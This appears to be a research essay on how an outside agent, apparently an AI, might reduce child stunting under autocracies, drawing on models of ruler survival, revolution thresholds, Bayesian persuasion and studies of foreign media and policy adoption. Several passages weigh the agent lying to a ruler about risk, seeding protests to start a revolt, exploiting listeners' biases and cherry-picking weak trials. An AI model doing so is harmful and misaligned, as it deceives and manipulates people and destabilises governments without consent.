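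Only the insecure ruler refuses the reform, and his refusal is rational because he would lose more in security than he would gain in wealth.

The general condition is short. Let $V$ be the value of office, $g$ what the reform would add to it, and $L$ the harm the ruler suffers if he is overthrown, such as prison or death. If the reform raises his risk of overthrow from $p$ to $p+d$, he gains from it only when

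$$(1-p-d)\,g > d\,(V+L).$$

The left side is the gain multiplied by the ruler's chance of surviving to enjoy it, and the right side is the added risk multiplied by everything he would lose. Suppose the reform above would raise his risk of overthrow from 5% to 15%. He accepts it if overthrow would cost him only his office (17 against 10), but refuses if it would also cost him something worth 200, such as his liberty (17 against 30). This fits another finding by Acemoglu and Robinson, that blocking is more likely when the political stakes are higher.

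Persuasion works by changing the ruler's estimates of these quantities. If he overestimates the danger of a vaccination campaign, a patient adviser may be able to correct him. If his estimate of $d$ is right and the condition fails, he has reason to refuse however well the adviser argues. The agent could lie about the risk, but the ruler's security service makes its own assessment, and if the lie leads to a coup, the agent may lose its access when the ruler falls. A very capable agent would do better to look for a different policy that helps nearly as many children with a much smaller $d$. Treating diarrhoea and adding vitamins to flour don't require a free press or open borders. Lifting restrictions on private trade might reduce stunting more, but it would also create rich people who don't owe their wealth to the ruler.

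A ruler is therefore most likely to follow good advice if he has money left after paying his coalition, expects to be in office when the results arrive, and would not create rivals by acting on it. Foreign governments could also improve the odds by offering him safe exile, which lowers $L$, but that depends on their cooperation, not on how good the advice is.

### Why a hated regime can look secure

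A ruler who refuses may still have to fear the public. In *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), the economist Timur Kuran asks why people so often fail to foresee revolutions. He recalls that the CIA described Iran as an island of stability in September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah fled. As late as December 1978, aides to Ayatollah Khomeini, who was leading the revolution from exile in France, were looking for a country that would take him when his French visa expired the following April.

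Kuran's explanation is preference falsification, in which social or political pressure leads people to say in public what they don't believe in private. In his model, a person deciding which side to support in public weighs reputation and integrity. Reputation matters because each side rewards its supporters, and can reward them better the more of them there are. Integrity matters because pretending is unpleasant, and more so the further the pretence is from what the person really believes. The person ignores how the country would fare under either side, because one person's declaration has almost no effect on which side wins.

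A simplified version shows how this produces a threshold for each person. Let $x$ run from 0, for someone who privately supports the government completely, to 1, for someone who completely opposes it. Let $S$ be the share of public support that the opposition appears to have, $r$ the weight the person gives to reputation, and $n$ the weight given to integrity. The person sides openly with the opposition when $rS + nx > r(1-S) + n(1-x)$, which simplifies to

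$$S > \frac{1}{2} + \frac{n}{r}\left(\frac{1}{2} - x\right).$$

If the two weights are equal, the threshold is $1-x$. Someone with $x = 0.7$ waits until the opposition has 30% support, and someone who completely opposes the government will join when it has almost none. If the police make reputation count twice as much, even the most determined opponent waits for 25%, so no protest starts even if most people detest the government.

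The same change makes the government's most loyal supporters desert it at 75% instead of 100%. In this version of the model, greater pressure to conform protects a government while it looks strong but speeds its collapse once it looks weak. Kuran also weights supporters unequally, so a lieutenant stationed in the capital counts for more than a peasant in an isolated region.

His cases show that a regime's apparent support is poor evidence of its real support. They can't be used to estimate how often revolutions take people by surprise, because he deliberately chose only ones that did. An agent that could hold frank private conversations with thousands of citizens might estimate a regime's real support much better than the CIA did, but it would still need to know how each of them would respond once others began to act.

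### One person in a hundred

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter defines a person's threshold for joining a riot as the proportion of the group that must join first. He imagines 100 people in a square, one at each threshold from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window without waiting for anyone. That brings in the person with threshold 1, the two of them bring in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting.

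If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody joins in because everyone else needs to see at least two people rioting first. The average threshold rises only from 49.50 to 49.51, but the number of rioters falls from 100 to one. Granovetter remarks that newspapers would describe the original case as a crowd of radicals rioting and the new one as a demented troublemaker breaking a window while solid citizens watched.

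Everyone joins only if the sequence of thresholds has no gap: at every level of participation $L$ from 0 to 99, more than $L$ people must have thresholds of $L$ or less. A forecaster therefore needs to know how many people have each of the lowest thresholds, which an opinion poll measuring average discontent doesn't show. When Granovetter ran simulations in which people gave more weight to friends' behaviour than to strangers', the crowd in which everyone would otherwise have rioted usually produced a single rioter.

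Even perfect knowledge of a city might not be enough to predict the size of a riot there. If thresholds from 0 to 99 are equally common in a large population and crowds of 100 form at random, 37% of the crowds contain nobody who will start a riot. Another 14% contain exactly one such person but nobody with a threshold of 1, who would join the first. About half of all crowds therefore produce no more than one rioter, while many more people can riot in the rest.

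Starting a revolt may be easier than predicting one. In the altered crowd, adding one person who protests whatever the others do is enough to get everyone to join. If the agent could supply enough such people to cover any likely gap, it would not need to know where the gap was.

The number of protesters needed to set off a crowd depends on how widely thresholds vary. Granovetter also considers a crowd whose thresholds are normally distributed with an average of 25. As the standard deviation increases, the number of rioters rises slowly to about six, then jumps to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of about 12.2. The last column below, which extends his model, shows how many extra people protesting regardless of what others do would set off nearly the whole crowd.

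| Standard deviation of thresholds | Protesters without help | Extra committed protesters needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 13 |
| 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 10 | 1 | 4 |
| 12 | 4 | 1 |
| 13 | Nearly all | 0 |

Four people are 4% of a group of 100, and they are easy to find. But if citizens respond to the share of the whole country that is protesting, a foreign agent would need 800,000 people to reach 4% in a country with 20 million adults. It can't recruit that many in a police state without being discovered, so it would have to start with a single square or factory and hope that news of the protest spread.

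Real crowds may also be less fragile than this. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) models people who occasionally act against their thresholds, joining too early or holding back too long. Counterintuitively, a small amount of this randomness made the outcome easier to predict, because when no one else's threshold had been met, someone usually joined by chance. Randomness could also start a protest in a group with too few people willing to go first, and these effects were stronger in larger groups.

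In a large country, then, one missing person probably matters little, and so does one well-placed recruit. A revolt that follows the agent's work might have begun without it. An agent that triggers an uprising three months early has less effect than television coverage of the uprising would suggest.

Repeated attempts help an organiser who can't tell which gathering will grow. In Granovetter's example, if each incident has a 10% chance of becoming a large riot, the chance that at least one of ten incidents will is 65%. But the police can learn from each failure and arrest the people who went first, who are those with the lowest thresholds. Field experiments have tested whether people's decisions to protest depend on what they expect others to do.

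A successful revolt might not help the children. Kuran notes that revolutionary regimes invariably turn to repression and indoctrination, and that their targets include people who risked their lives for the revolution. He suggests they do this because the new leaders remember how quickly their predecessors lost support. Even kinder leaders would inherit the same clinics and have less of the ten years left.

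Thresholds could help the stunting campaign more directly, through a cascade that needn't alarm the government. Granovetter applies his model to women in Korean villages who wait to adopt birth control until enough of their neighbours have. He suggests that thresholds and friendships could affect adoption more than any feature of the programme. If mothers adopt new infant feeding practices similarly, the agent should first concentrate on a few villages and get each past its tipping point. Spreading the same effort across the country could leave only a few isolated adopters in each place.

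### How far evidence can move a rational listener

Ministers and citizens might also change their minds because someone shows them evidence. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) calculates how much a persuader can gain by choosing which evidence to produce. The listener in their model updates beliefs by the rules of probability and knows the persuader has an agenda.

A prosecutor wants a conviction. The judge initially puts the probability of guilt at 0.3 and convicts only if it rises to at least 0.5, so she acquits if she sees no evidence. If the prosecutor runs an investigation that always reveals the truth, she convicts 30% of the time. He can raise that rate with a less accurate investigation, as long as he designs it in advance and reports the result honestly.

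Suppose a prosecutor brings 100 defendants before a judge, and 30 of them are guilty. The best investigation for the prosecutor gives the result "guilty" for all 30 guilty defendants and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones, and clears the other 40. Half of the 60 defendants with a "guilty" result are guilty, so the judge's belief in the guilt of each is exactly 0.5 and she convicts. She convicts 60% of the defendants although she knows that 70% are innocent and exactly what the prosecutor has done.

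No investigation can do better. A rational listener's beliefs after seeing the evidence must average out to her belief beforehand, which is called the prior. If she could expect the evidence to make her more convinced on average, she should already be more convinced now. Let $q$ be the probability of conviction. Her average belief is at least 0.5 when she convicts and at least 0 when she acquits, so

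$$0.3 \ge 0.5\,q + 0\,(1-q), \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad q \le \frac{0.3}{0.5} = 0.6.$$

In general, the chance of persuading a listener with evidence is at most their prior belief divided by the level of belief at which they will act, unless the prior is already high enough for them to act. Suppose a minister thinks there is a 10% chance that a food programme is politically safe, and will approve it only if he becomes 90% sure. Before anyone knows whether the programme is safe, the chance of winning him over with evidence is at most 11%, however intelligent the persuader is.

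This limit is less discouraging for an agent whose claim is true. The 60% is an average over guilty and innocent defendants, and the best investigation convicts every guilty one. More generally, the limit is on how often evidence can make a listener act on a claim, counting true and false claims together. If the programme is safe and a trial of it can prove that, the result will convince even a sceptical minister.

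An agent that knows more than the minister can take advantage of this. Suppose the minister thinks a conclusive trial has a 30% chance of success, while the agent correctly puts the chance at 90%. The minister then sees a 30% chance that the trial will change his mind, while the agent sees a 90% chance. Alonso and Câmara model such disagreements in *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, using the example of a politician who wants a bureaucrat to work harder on a new policy. If both start with the same beliefs, no experiment will raise the bureaucrat's effort on average, but one may if their beliefs differ.

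The agent also has to find out what its listener believes, and the listener's behaviour may reveal little about this. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) considers an inexperienced prosecutor who knows only that the judge convicts 40% of defendants. By the averaging rule, her prior probability of guilt could be as low as 0.2, if she is barely persuaded of guilt whenever she convicts and certain of innocence whenever she acquits. It could be as high as 0.7, if she is certain of guilt whenever she convicts and almost persuaded of it whenever she acquits. An outsider who watches which projects a ministry approves has the same difficulty working out what its officials believe.

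Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the persuader controls what evidence the listener sees, can't pay or threaten her, and must commit in advance to report whatever the investigation finds. They show that a persuader who can't make such a commitment never does better, so the result is an upper bound for anyone facing a rational listener. Real listeners misjudge probabilities, forget who told them something and respond to flattery. An agent that exploits these weaknesses could exceed the bound, but measuring by how much would take experiments.

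Commitment is a serious problem for a foreign adviser. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* analyses reports that come from an honest institution with some probability and otherwise contain whatever the persuader wants. The same idea can be applied to the prosecutor. Suppose the judge suspects that he may have swapped the real report for a fake one that always reads "guilty". As long as the probability of a swap is below 3/7, or about 43%, he can compensate with a stricter investigation, and the conviction rate stays at 60%. Above 43%, even a perfect investigation can't raise her belief that the defendant is guilty to 0.5, so she never convicts. An agent that a ruler distrusts this much would gain nothing from better evidence until it found someone he trusts to check it.

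### How a regime answers an outside persuader

The economist Sergei Guriev and the political scientist Daniel Treisman argue that many recent dictators, whom they call informational autocrats, rely less on mass terror than their predecessors did and more on convincing the public that they are competent. Ordinary citizens can't observe competence directly, so they judge it from their living standards and the news. Better-informed people might tell them the truth, so rulers censor some of these people and buy the support of others.

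The arithmetic in the prosecutor example also applies to rulers. Suppose 30% of rulers are competent, and citizens support any ruler they think is at least 50% likely to be competent. If rulers fully control the news, up to 60% of them can keep public support. If a foreign broadcaster revealed the truth about all of them, only the competent 30% would keep that support. The incompetent half of the supported rulers therefore have strong reasons to keep the broadcaster out.

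A ruler of this kind has reason to accept help that makes him look competent. He may welcome a nutrition programme that carries his name but refuse an independent survey of child height, since bad results would embarrass him. The agent could let him take all the credit, but without the survey it would have trouble finding out whether stunting had fallen.

If an outside campaign reaches the public, the regime can jam its broadcasts or punish listeners, which raises the threshold at which people will speak openly. It can also attack the source's credibility. In the simple model, reports can still move a public that sees a 40% chance they are fake, but not one that sees a 45% chance. Real citizens differ in how suspicious they are, so the campaign would lose influence more gradually. Still, a government may find it much easier to spread doubt about a foreign broadcaster than to disprove its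 reports.

Some regimes make concessions instead. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* models leaders who face a threat of revolution. Such a leader can restrict freedom of assembly and information, which makes it harder for opponents to organise, or provide more public goods to appease them. The choice depends partly on where the government gets its revenue. A plausible reason is that stopping people from meeting and communicating may reduce revenue from taxes on their work a good deal but has little effect on oil revenue. Public pressure could therefore bring food and clinics without a revolt where the government relies on taxes, but where it relies on oil, the same campaign might leave people with less information and no more food.

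## Natural experiments on leaders and foreign media

Models can show which rulers have reason to listen to an adviser, but not how much a country's fortunes depend on its ruler or how much foreign broadcasts change what people think of their government. Researchers have used natural experiments to estimate both. They have studied what happened after leaders died unexpectedly in office, and compared towns that receive a foreign television signal with towns where hills block it.

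### When a leader dies in office

Advice to a ruler can improve living standards only if the ruler's decisions affect them. In *Do Leaders Matter?*, Jones and Olken (2005) tested whether leaders affect economic growth by studying those who died in office of illness or in accidents. They used these deaths because growth affects who stays in power but has little to do with the timing of a heart attack or a plane crash. They left out assassinations, which economic trouble may provoke. In 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, 77 leaders died in office of illness or in accidents, and 57 of those deaths had enough data before and after to be useful.

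For each death, they compared average growth in income per person over the five years before and the five years after, leaving out the year of the death. The average change was almost zero, which makes sense if a successor is as likely to be worse as better. So they asked whether the changes, up or down, were larger than usual for those countries.

Suppose annual growth varies by luck with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The difference between two averages of $T$ years then has a variance of $2\sigma^2/T$, even if leaders don't matter. If leaders do matter, and the quality of one tells us nothing about the next, the variance rises by $2\theta^2$, where $\theta$ is the extra growth that comes from a leader one standard deviation better than average. Let $J$ be the actual variance divided by the variance expected from luck. Then

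$$J = 1 + \frac{T\theta^2}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \theta = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{J-1}{T}}.$$

Jones and Olken found a $J$ of 1.31. If $\sigma$ is about six percentage points and $T$ is five years, $\theta$ is about 1.5 percentage points of growth a year. This is the difference in annual growth between an average leader and one who is one standard deviation above average, or better than about five leaders in six.

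The effect came from the autocracies. For the 29 autocrats, $J$ was 1.62 and the effect was 2.1 points a year, which would make people about 23% richer over ten years. For the 22 democratic leaders, $J$ was 1.00, the value expected by chance. The evidence is reasonably strong but not overwhelming. If leaders made no difference, changes as large as those across all 57 deaths would occur about 6% of the time by one of the study's two tests and about 2% by the other.

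Mozambique's economy shrank by 7.7% a year under Samora Machel, who nationalised all private land and faced an insurgency. He died in a plane crash in 1986, and his successor, Joaquim Chissano, moved towards free markets and peace. By the time of Jones and Olken's study, growth since then had averaged 2.4% a year. But they picked this case because it was one of the most dramatic, and many of the other leaders' deaths made no visible difference.

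Two further results are less encouraging for a campaign against stunting. Inflation changed after autocrats died, but Jones and Olken found no persuasive evidence of changes in government spending, trade or armed conflict. A ruler can order the central bank to stop printing money, but a feeding programme needs thousands of people to carry out the order. Jones and Olken also found no effect of leaders on growth in the poorest third of countries, and suggest that weak state institutions may limit what leaders there can do. With only 15 deaths in that group, they could easily have missed a real effect.

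### Telling leadership from luck

An unexpected change of leader might disrupt an economy no matter who takes over. Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, used simulations to show that this disruption could produce an apparent effect in Jones and Olken's study of leaders' deaths even if all leaders were equally good. Jones and Olken had partly guarded against this by repeating their test without the first year or two after each death, and the effect for autocrats remained.

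Berry and Fowler's own test includes all leaders, regardless of how they left office. They measure how much of the variation in a country's growth its leaders appear to explain, then shuffle the order of the leaders, keeping the length of each one's rule, and measure again. The shuffled leaders still appeared to explain 24.4% of the variation on average, because any way of dividing history into periods will fit some of the ups and downs in growth. The real order explained 27.5%, and only three of 1,000 shuffles explained more.

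Using data from 1876 to 2010, they estimate that a leader one standard deviation above average adds about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth, almost the same as Jones and Olken's figure. For countries that were always autocracies, the estimate is about two points, although chance alone would produce a result that strong about 5% of the time. They find little evidence of an effect in countries that were always democracies. The two methods have different weaknesses, so their agreement is good evidence that autocrats affect growth.

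Identifying which autocrats are good for growth is much harder. Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, estimated how much each of 650 leaders who had ruled for at least three years contributed to growth, and could distinguish only about 45 of these contributions from zero. Luck makes the estimates imprecise. If growth varies by five percentage points a year for reasons unrelated to the leader, its ten-year average still varies by about 1.6 points, as much as the difference between an average leader and a good one.

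Easterly and Pennings found that estimating a leader's effect from average growth during their rule produces larger errors than assuming all leaders are the same. Their best method divides the apparent effect by about six, so if a country grows three percentage points faster than expected under a leader, the best guess is that the leader contributed about half a point. Autocrats seem to differ more in quality than democratic leaders, but their countries' growth also fluctuates more, so they are no more likely to stand out.

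An agent choosing which ambitious general to support could therefore learn little from the candidates' past results. The agent's own influence is also hard to evaluate. An adviser who turned an average autocrat into a good one would have achieved a great deal, but the improvement might not be visible in ten years of that country's growth figures.

### From replacing a ruler to advising one

A ruler's death brings in a successor, often with different beliefs, allies and enemies. The successor may be able to adopt a land reform, for example, only because he depends on different supporters. An adviser has to work with the existing ruler and the coalition that keeps him in power.

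If an adviser improved an autocrat's decisions by a tenth of a standard deviation, Jones and Olken's estimate implies that annual growth would rise by 0.21 percentage points, making the country about 2% richer after ten years. An improvement of a whole standard deviation would make it 23% richer. The right fraction can't be estimated from studies of leaders' deaths, because those studies don't involve attempts at persuasion. An adviser might also have a larger effect than replacing the ruler would, by proposing a policy that none of the likely successors would have thought of.

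Among autocracies, Jones and Olken found the clearest effects where there were no political parties, though this finding is based on nine leaders' deaths. An adviser who can win over the leader may have the most influence in such a country, but the leader can also reverse the resulting policy on his own a year later.

### West German television in East Germany

The best-known natural experiment on influencing the public comes from communist East Germany, where most people could receive uncensored West German television news in their own language. Simply comparing viewers with non-viewers can't test many scholars' assumption that the broadcasts weakened the regime, because people who already disliked the government may have been more eager to watch.

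*Opium for the Masses* (Kern and Hainmueller, 2009) instead used geographic differences in reception. The Dresden district, in the south-east, was far from the western transmitters, and its terrain blocked much of the signal. People could hardly move house for better reception, since the state controlled jobs and housing was very scarce. The study drew on a once-secret survey of 3,564 people, mostly teenagers and young adults, from the winter of 1988–89, less than a year before the Berlin Wall fell. Respondents filled in unmarked questionnaires in groups and put them in a sealed urn, which should have made them less likely to hide their real views, though some may still have done so.

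About 98% of those who answered in seven other districts watched West German television at least occasionally, compared with 32% in the Dresden district. The method attributes the whole difference in regime support between these places to the difference in viewing:

$$\text{effect of watching} = \frac{\text{support elsewhere} - \text{support in Dresden}}{\text{share watching elsewhere} - \text{share watching in Dresden}}.$$

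If average support is 0.10 points higher on a four-point scale in areas with reception, and the share of people watching is 0.66 higher, then watching raises support by about 0.15 points (0.10 divided by 0.66). This estimate applies to people who watch if they have reception and don't if they lack it.

Watching West German television increased East Germans' support for their regime. After adjusting for age, sex and parents' occupations, Kern and Hainmueller estimate a rise of 0.19 to 0.26 points on a four-point scale, depending on the question, which they describe as an increase of 11% to 15%. They think the main reason was that television offered an escape from a dull life. Watching raised satisfaction with leisure activities by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale, and viewers seem to have been more interested in the entertainment than in the politics.

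Applications to emigrate show the same pattern, and they are less likely than survey answers to reflect politeness, because applicants risked losing their jobs. Within the Dresden district, counties without reception had about 6.0 new applications per 1,000 residents in an average year between 1985 and 1988, compared with 2.8 in counties with at least partial reception, though the comparison covers only 16 counties. In the town of Weissenberg, where residents had illegally put up a satellite dish, the mayor and local party officials claimed that people had become more content and had withdrawn all their applications to leave. But the officials were pleading to keep the dish, so they had a reason to exaggerate.

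The study's biggest weakness is that almost all its evidence about life without Western television comes from one district, Dresden. Kern and Hainmueller found that Dresden resembled the other districts in income-related measures, housing and its votes in 1946, and they got a similar result using 167 people from Greifswald, a northern town with poor reception. Even so, the difference in support for the regime could come from contentment among people who had Western television or from resentment among people who knew that everyone else had it. If resentment explains it, giving the whole country a foreign channel might have increased support for the regime much less than the study implies.

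According to The Monkey Cage's *Did Western Broadcasting Help Spur the East German Revolution?* (2011), Kern used the same gaps in reception in a later article and concluded that West German television did not help to spur the revolution of 1989. He argued that television did not hasten the regime's fall by showing people that others were protesting, which it could have done even if the regime was more popular.

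### Other effects of the same broadcasts

Many other studies have since used the map of television reception. In *Mixed Signals from the West*, a 2026 conference poster, Hartmann and Andrea Bernini found that access to West German television reduced schooling by 0.41 years. They argue that Western programmes made East German schools, with their compulsory ideology, seem less worthwhile. People who had finished their education before the broadcasts began showed no effect, which supports this account. Viewers may therefore have become more satisfied with the regime and less willing to invest in what it offered them.

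| Outcome | Effect of access to West German television |
|---|---|
| Support for the regime, 1988–89 | Higher |
| Years of schooling | 0.41 lower |
| Smoking among women | 10.7 percentage points higher |
| Smoking among men | No measurable effect |
| Votes for extremist parties after reunification | Lower |
| Turnout after reunification | Higher |

The smoking figures are from *The effect of West German television on smoking and health*, a 2025 working paper that attributes the difference between the sexes to the strong East German stigma against women who smoked. The voting results, from *Media content's role in the making of a democrat*, cover the decade after reunification, when the whole country could watch the same programmes. Hartmann's doctoral dissertation adds that Western reporting on pollution increased environmental concern and activism, and that watching Western television reduced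 xenophobia.

Foreign media can evidently change a society in ways that last for years. But these studies all use mostly the same comparison areas, so an unnoticed peculiarity of Dresden could have distorted several of them. Few of the effects look like something a broadcaster planned. A channel that made smoking fashionable among young women could work against a campaign to reduce stunting, because smoking during pregnancy slows a baby's growth.

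### Media that weakened governments or helped protesters

Other natural experiments have found that outside information can reduce support for a government, as East Germany's rulers originally feared. In *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (2021), Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya compared regions that received fast mobile internet at different times. Approval of the government fell as coverage spread, but only where the internet was uncensored. It fell more where the state censored newspapers and television. Better mobile coverage also made people more aware of actual corruption.

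Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova studied VK, Russia's largest social network, in *Social Media and Protest Participation* (2020). VK's founder started it while at university in St Petersburg, and it spread early to the home towns of students who happened to be there with him. Cities that had more users for this reason had more protest in 2011, even though VK seems to have increased support for the government. The network probably made protests easier to organise. In terms of Granovetter's model, people could see that others were going, so more of them reached their thresholds without changing their opinion of the government.

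Wartime radio had a similar effect in Italy. In *War of the Waves* (2020), Gagliarducci and colleagues used changes in sunspot activity, which affect how far radio waves travel, to study BBC broadcasts to German-occupied Italy. Resistance activity increased when reception was better. The broadcasts appear to have helped fighters coordinate, but had no lasting effect on the wider population's willingness to oppose the occupiers.

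Reviews of many studies also find that digital media have mixed effects. In 2025, Xia, Ye and Debnath repeated an earlier review with studies published up to March 2024. SynoSys' *New replication study examines the influence of digital media on democracy* reports that they confirmed that digital media increase political participation and access to information, but also polarisation and distrust of institutions. Some of the underlying studies show only correlations, and distrust of institutions doesn't necessarily make a government change its policies.

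These results probably differ from East Germany's largely because people used the media for different purposes. East Germans could watch Western news, but they mainly wanted entertainment, and they already knew about their own shortages. Mobile internet could reveal corruption that a censored press had hidden. VK and the BBC also helped people who were already willing to act find out when and where to do so, which a television drama can't do. However, the studies cover different countries, decades and outcomes, so no one can be sure which differences mattered most.

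### What a campaign could do differently

Nobody adjusted West German television to produce a political result in Dresden or Leipzig, so the studies estimate the combined effect of a mixture of programmes. Large effects in opposite directions may partly cancel out in that estimate. Suppose entertainment raises viewers' support for a regime by six percentage points and news lowers it by four. The study would find a rise of two points. An agent that worked this out could broadcast only news, but if only a fifth of the population then watched, national support would fall by 0.8 points. To have a larger effect, the agent would have to find programmes that people wanted to watch and learned something from, and it could test many of them.

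A government can adapt too. After the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, communist youth squads tore down hundreds of aerials that pointed west, but this was so unpopular that the authorities soon gave up. By the late 1980s they saw Western television as a way of keeping people content, and in August 1988 the party leadership lifted almost all restrictions on private satellite dishes. The leadership would probably have been less tolerant of a channel that was turning viewers against it.

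Comparing regions can also miss a campaign's most important effects. If viewers in Leipzig tell relatives in Dresden what they have seen, opinion changes in both places and the measured difference shrinks. If a broadcast persuades the minister of health in East Berlin to feed children better, children in Dresden benefit as much as children in Leipzig, so the comparison shows no effect.

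## Field experiments with officials, protesters and citizens

In a field experiment, researchers can choose both the message and who receives it, unlike in a study of West German television. Economists and political scientists have run such experiments with officials who can change policy, students deciding whether to protest, and ordinary readers, listeners and voters.

### Telling mayors what works

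For *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues worked with Brazil's National Confederation of Municipalities, which trains and advises mayors. Its convention in Brasília in late 2016 brought together 1,818 mayors of small and medium-sized towns who were about to start a new term. The researchers invited 881 of them, chosen at random, to an optional 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. A Brazilian instructor showed a sample letter, went through the results of several trials and handed out a printed summary. The other 937 mayors were not invited.

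About 38% of the invited mayors attended the session. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who didn't know which mayors had been invited phoned the town halls. In the group without invitations, 32% of towns were sending reminders. Attending the session raised that share by about 10 percentage points. Because most invited mayors didn't attend, the average gain across all invited mayors' towns was only about four points. The estimated effect of attending is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of effects compatible with the data) from about zero to 21 points.

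The information also seems to have spread within the town halls. Tax officials whose mayors had attended the session estimated more accurately how well the letters work, although the officials had not been there themselves.

One short talk can therefore change what a government does more than a year later. But this policy was very easy to adopt, because reminder letters cost little, offend almost nobody and bring in revenue that the mayors wanted. The session also took place at an event run by an organisation they trusted. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that a recommendation without any evidence might have worked just as well. The mayors were elected and had real power over local policy, whereas a district official in a closed state may need permission from the capital to change a reminder letter.

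### How officials weigh evidence

In a separate experiment, Hjort and colleagues asked 764 Brazilian municipal officials, most of them mayors, how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their town. They then offered to reveal the results of a real study. In exchange, officials were willing to give up an average of about $36 worth of tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States. Those who saw the results moved their estimates, on average, about a third of the way towards the study's, though roughly a quarter of officials did not change theirs at all.

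How far should they have moved? That depends on how sure they were beforehand and how precise the study was. If both kinds of uncertainty follow a bell curve, the rules of probability give the new evidence a weight of

$$k = \frac{v_0^2}{v_0^2 + v^2},$$

where $v_0$ is the standard deviation of the official's own estimate and $v$ is the standard error of the study. Suppose a minister thinks a feeding programme cuts stunting by 2 points, give or take 1, and a trial finds a cut of 5 points. If the trial's standard error is 1 point, $k$ is one half and the minister should now expect 3.5 points. If the standard error is 3 points, $k$ is one tenth and the minister should expect only 2.3.

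Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, tested whether people who work in international development follow this rule. About one-fifth of the 400 participants were government policymakers, and the rest were aid-agency staff and researchers. They were recruited mainly through the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. Participants assigned probabilities to the possible effects of a programme, saw invented results from two studies, and then assigned probabilities again. They gave more weight to better-than-expected results than to worse-than-expected ones. They also seemed to pay too little attention to how precise the results were, though the evidence for this was weaker. Policymakers began with higher expectations than researchers and were more certain of them, despite knowing less about the programmes.

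These errors persist as studies accumulate. Vivalt and Coville estimate that after six studies, a typical participant would expect an effect of 4.5 percentage points, while an unbiased reader would expect 4.1. The participant would also be too confident in that estimate. Hjort and colleagues found no preference for good news among Brazilian officials, so this bias may not be universal.

In another part of the experiment, participants divided money between cash transfers, school meals and further research, knowing that the researchers would carry out one participant's choice. Seeing estimates for cash transfers that were one point higher raised the share participants gave to transfers by about 7 percentage points. All of this happened in a single session, however, so it doesn't show what officials do about the evidence a year later.

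An unscrupulous agent could exploit these habits by showing a minister small, imprecise trials that happened to produce large effects. This would probably work until the programme's results fell short of his expectations. An honest agent could simply tell him how many people were in each study, since participants judged precision better from that number than from the equivalent confidence interval.

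### Why cities drop measures that work

Officials who believe the evidence may still not act on it. In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (2024), DellaVigna, Kim and Linos followed up 73 trials that 30 American cities had run between 2015 and 2019 with the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that tests small changes in how governments communicate. One trial compared a city's usual letter about unpaid traffic fines with a simpler version. In most of the other trials, the city had not sent any similar communication before. On average, the tested messages raised the outcome the city cared about, such as the share of people paying, by 1.9 percentage points from a base of 15%.

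Conditions for adoption were very favorable. The cities had helped design the measures, cleared the legal and political obstacles to them, and tested them on their own residents. Yet when the researchers asked two to six years later, the cities were using the tested message in only 27% of cases.

| Trials in which | Share adopted |
|---|---|
| The estimated effect was negative | 25% |
| The effect was positive but not statistically significant | 25% |
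| The effect was positive and statistically significant | 30% |
| The city's contact person had left | 19% |
| The contact person still worked for the city | 33% |
| The communication was new | 12% |
| The city already sent a similar communication | 67% |

How well a measure had worked made little difference to whether cities adopted it. Cities adopted the measures with the largest effects somewhat more often than those with the smallest (38% against 17%), but in a sample this small, that gap could be due to chance. The gap in adoption between new and existing communications was 55 percentage points, which is too large to be due to chance. Academics and behavioural-science staff had forecast a gap of 11 points.

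DellaVigna and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to organisational inertia. A city that already sends a letter every month has someone whose job is to send it, and improving it means changing the text once. When a letter was created only for the trial, someone has to set up a new routine to keep sending it. The cities that failed to adopt a new communication stopped sending one altogether rather than choosing a different wording.

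Cost and differences between cities explain the gap less well, since it was similar for emails, which cost almost nothing to send, and appeared between trials within the same city. Forgetting doesn't seem to be the main problem either, since DellaVigna and colleagues report that 14 of 15 city contacts recalled their trial's result correctly years later. When asked what would help most, city employees ranked priority from decision-makers first and stronger evidence near the bottom.

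The measures that cities adopted improved outcomes by an estimated 0.89 points per trial, averaged over all the trials. If a brilliant designer had made every measure 50% more effective but cities had adopted them at the same rate, the gain would have risen only to about 1.3 points. Someone of ordinary talent who persuaded the cities to keep using every effective measure they had tested would have raised it to 2.70 points.

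A capable agent might also help a department adopt a new routine, for instance by doing the clerical work it requires. But the agent would need the department's permission and access to its records, and a human contractor with the same access could also send letters.

Authoritarian governments do not necessarily adopt fewer of the policies they test. DellaVigna and colleagues cite work by Wang and Yang on 633 policies that China tried out in some regions, 54% of which were later rolled out nationally. That rate isn't comparable with the American one, because the Chinese policies were far larger and had the backing of central ministries, but it does show that an autocracy can expand its trials when the central government wants to. However, the choice of sites and extra effort from local politicians probably biased the results of the Chinese trials, so a programme that did well in its trial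 districts could do much worse in the rest of the country.

### When people expect a crowd

Activists usually work outside the government's routines, so they need to know what makes people turn up. In Granovetter's threshold model, people become more willing to protest as more others do. *Protests as Strategic Games* (Cantoni, Yang and colleagues, 2019) tested this in Hong Kong before the democracy march of 1 July 2016, one of a series held every year on the anniversary of the territory's return to China.

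A week before a protest march, researchers asked students at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology whether they planned to go and what share of the other survey participants they thought were planning to. The true figure was 17%. In a second survey, the day before the march, the researchers told a random two-thirds of the students this figure. Two weeks after the march, they asked the students whether they had gone. 1,234 students completed all three surveys.

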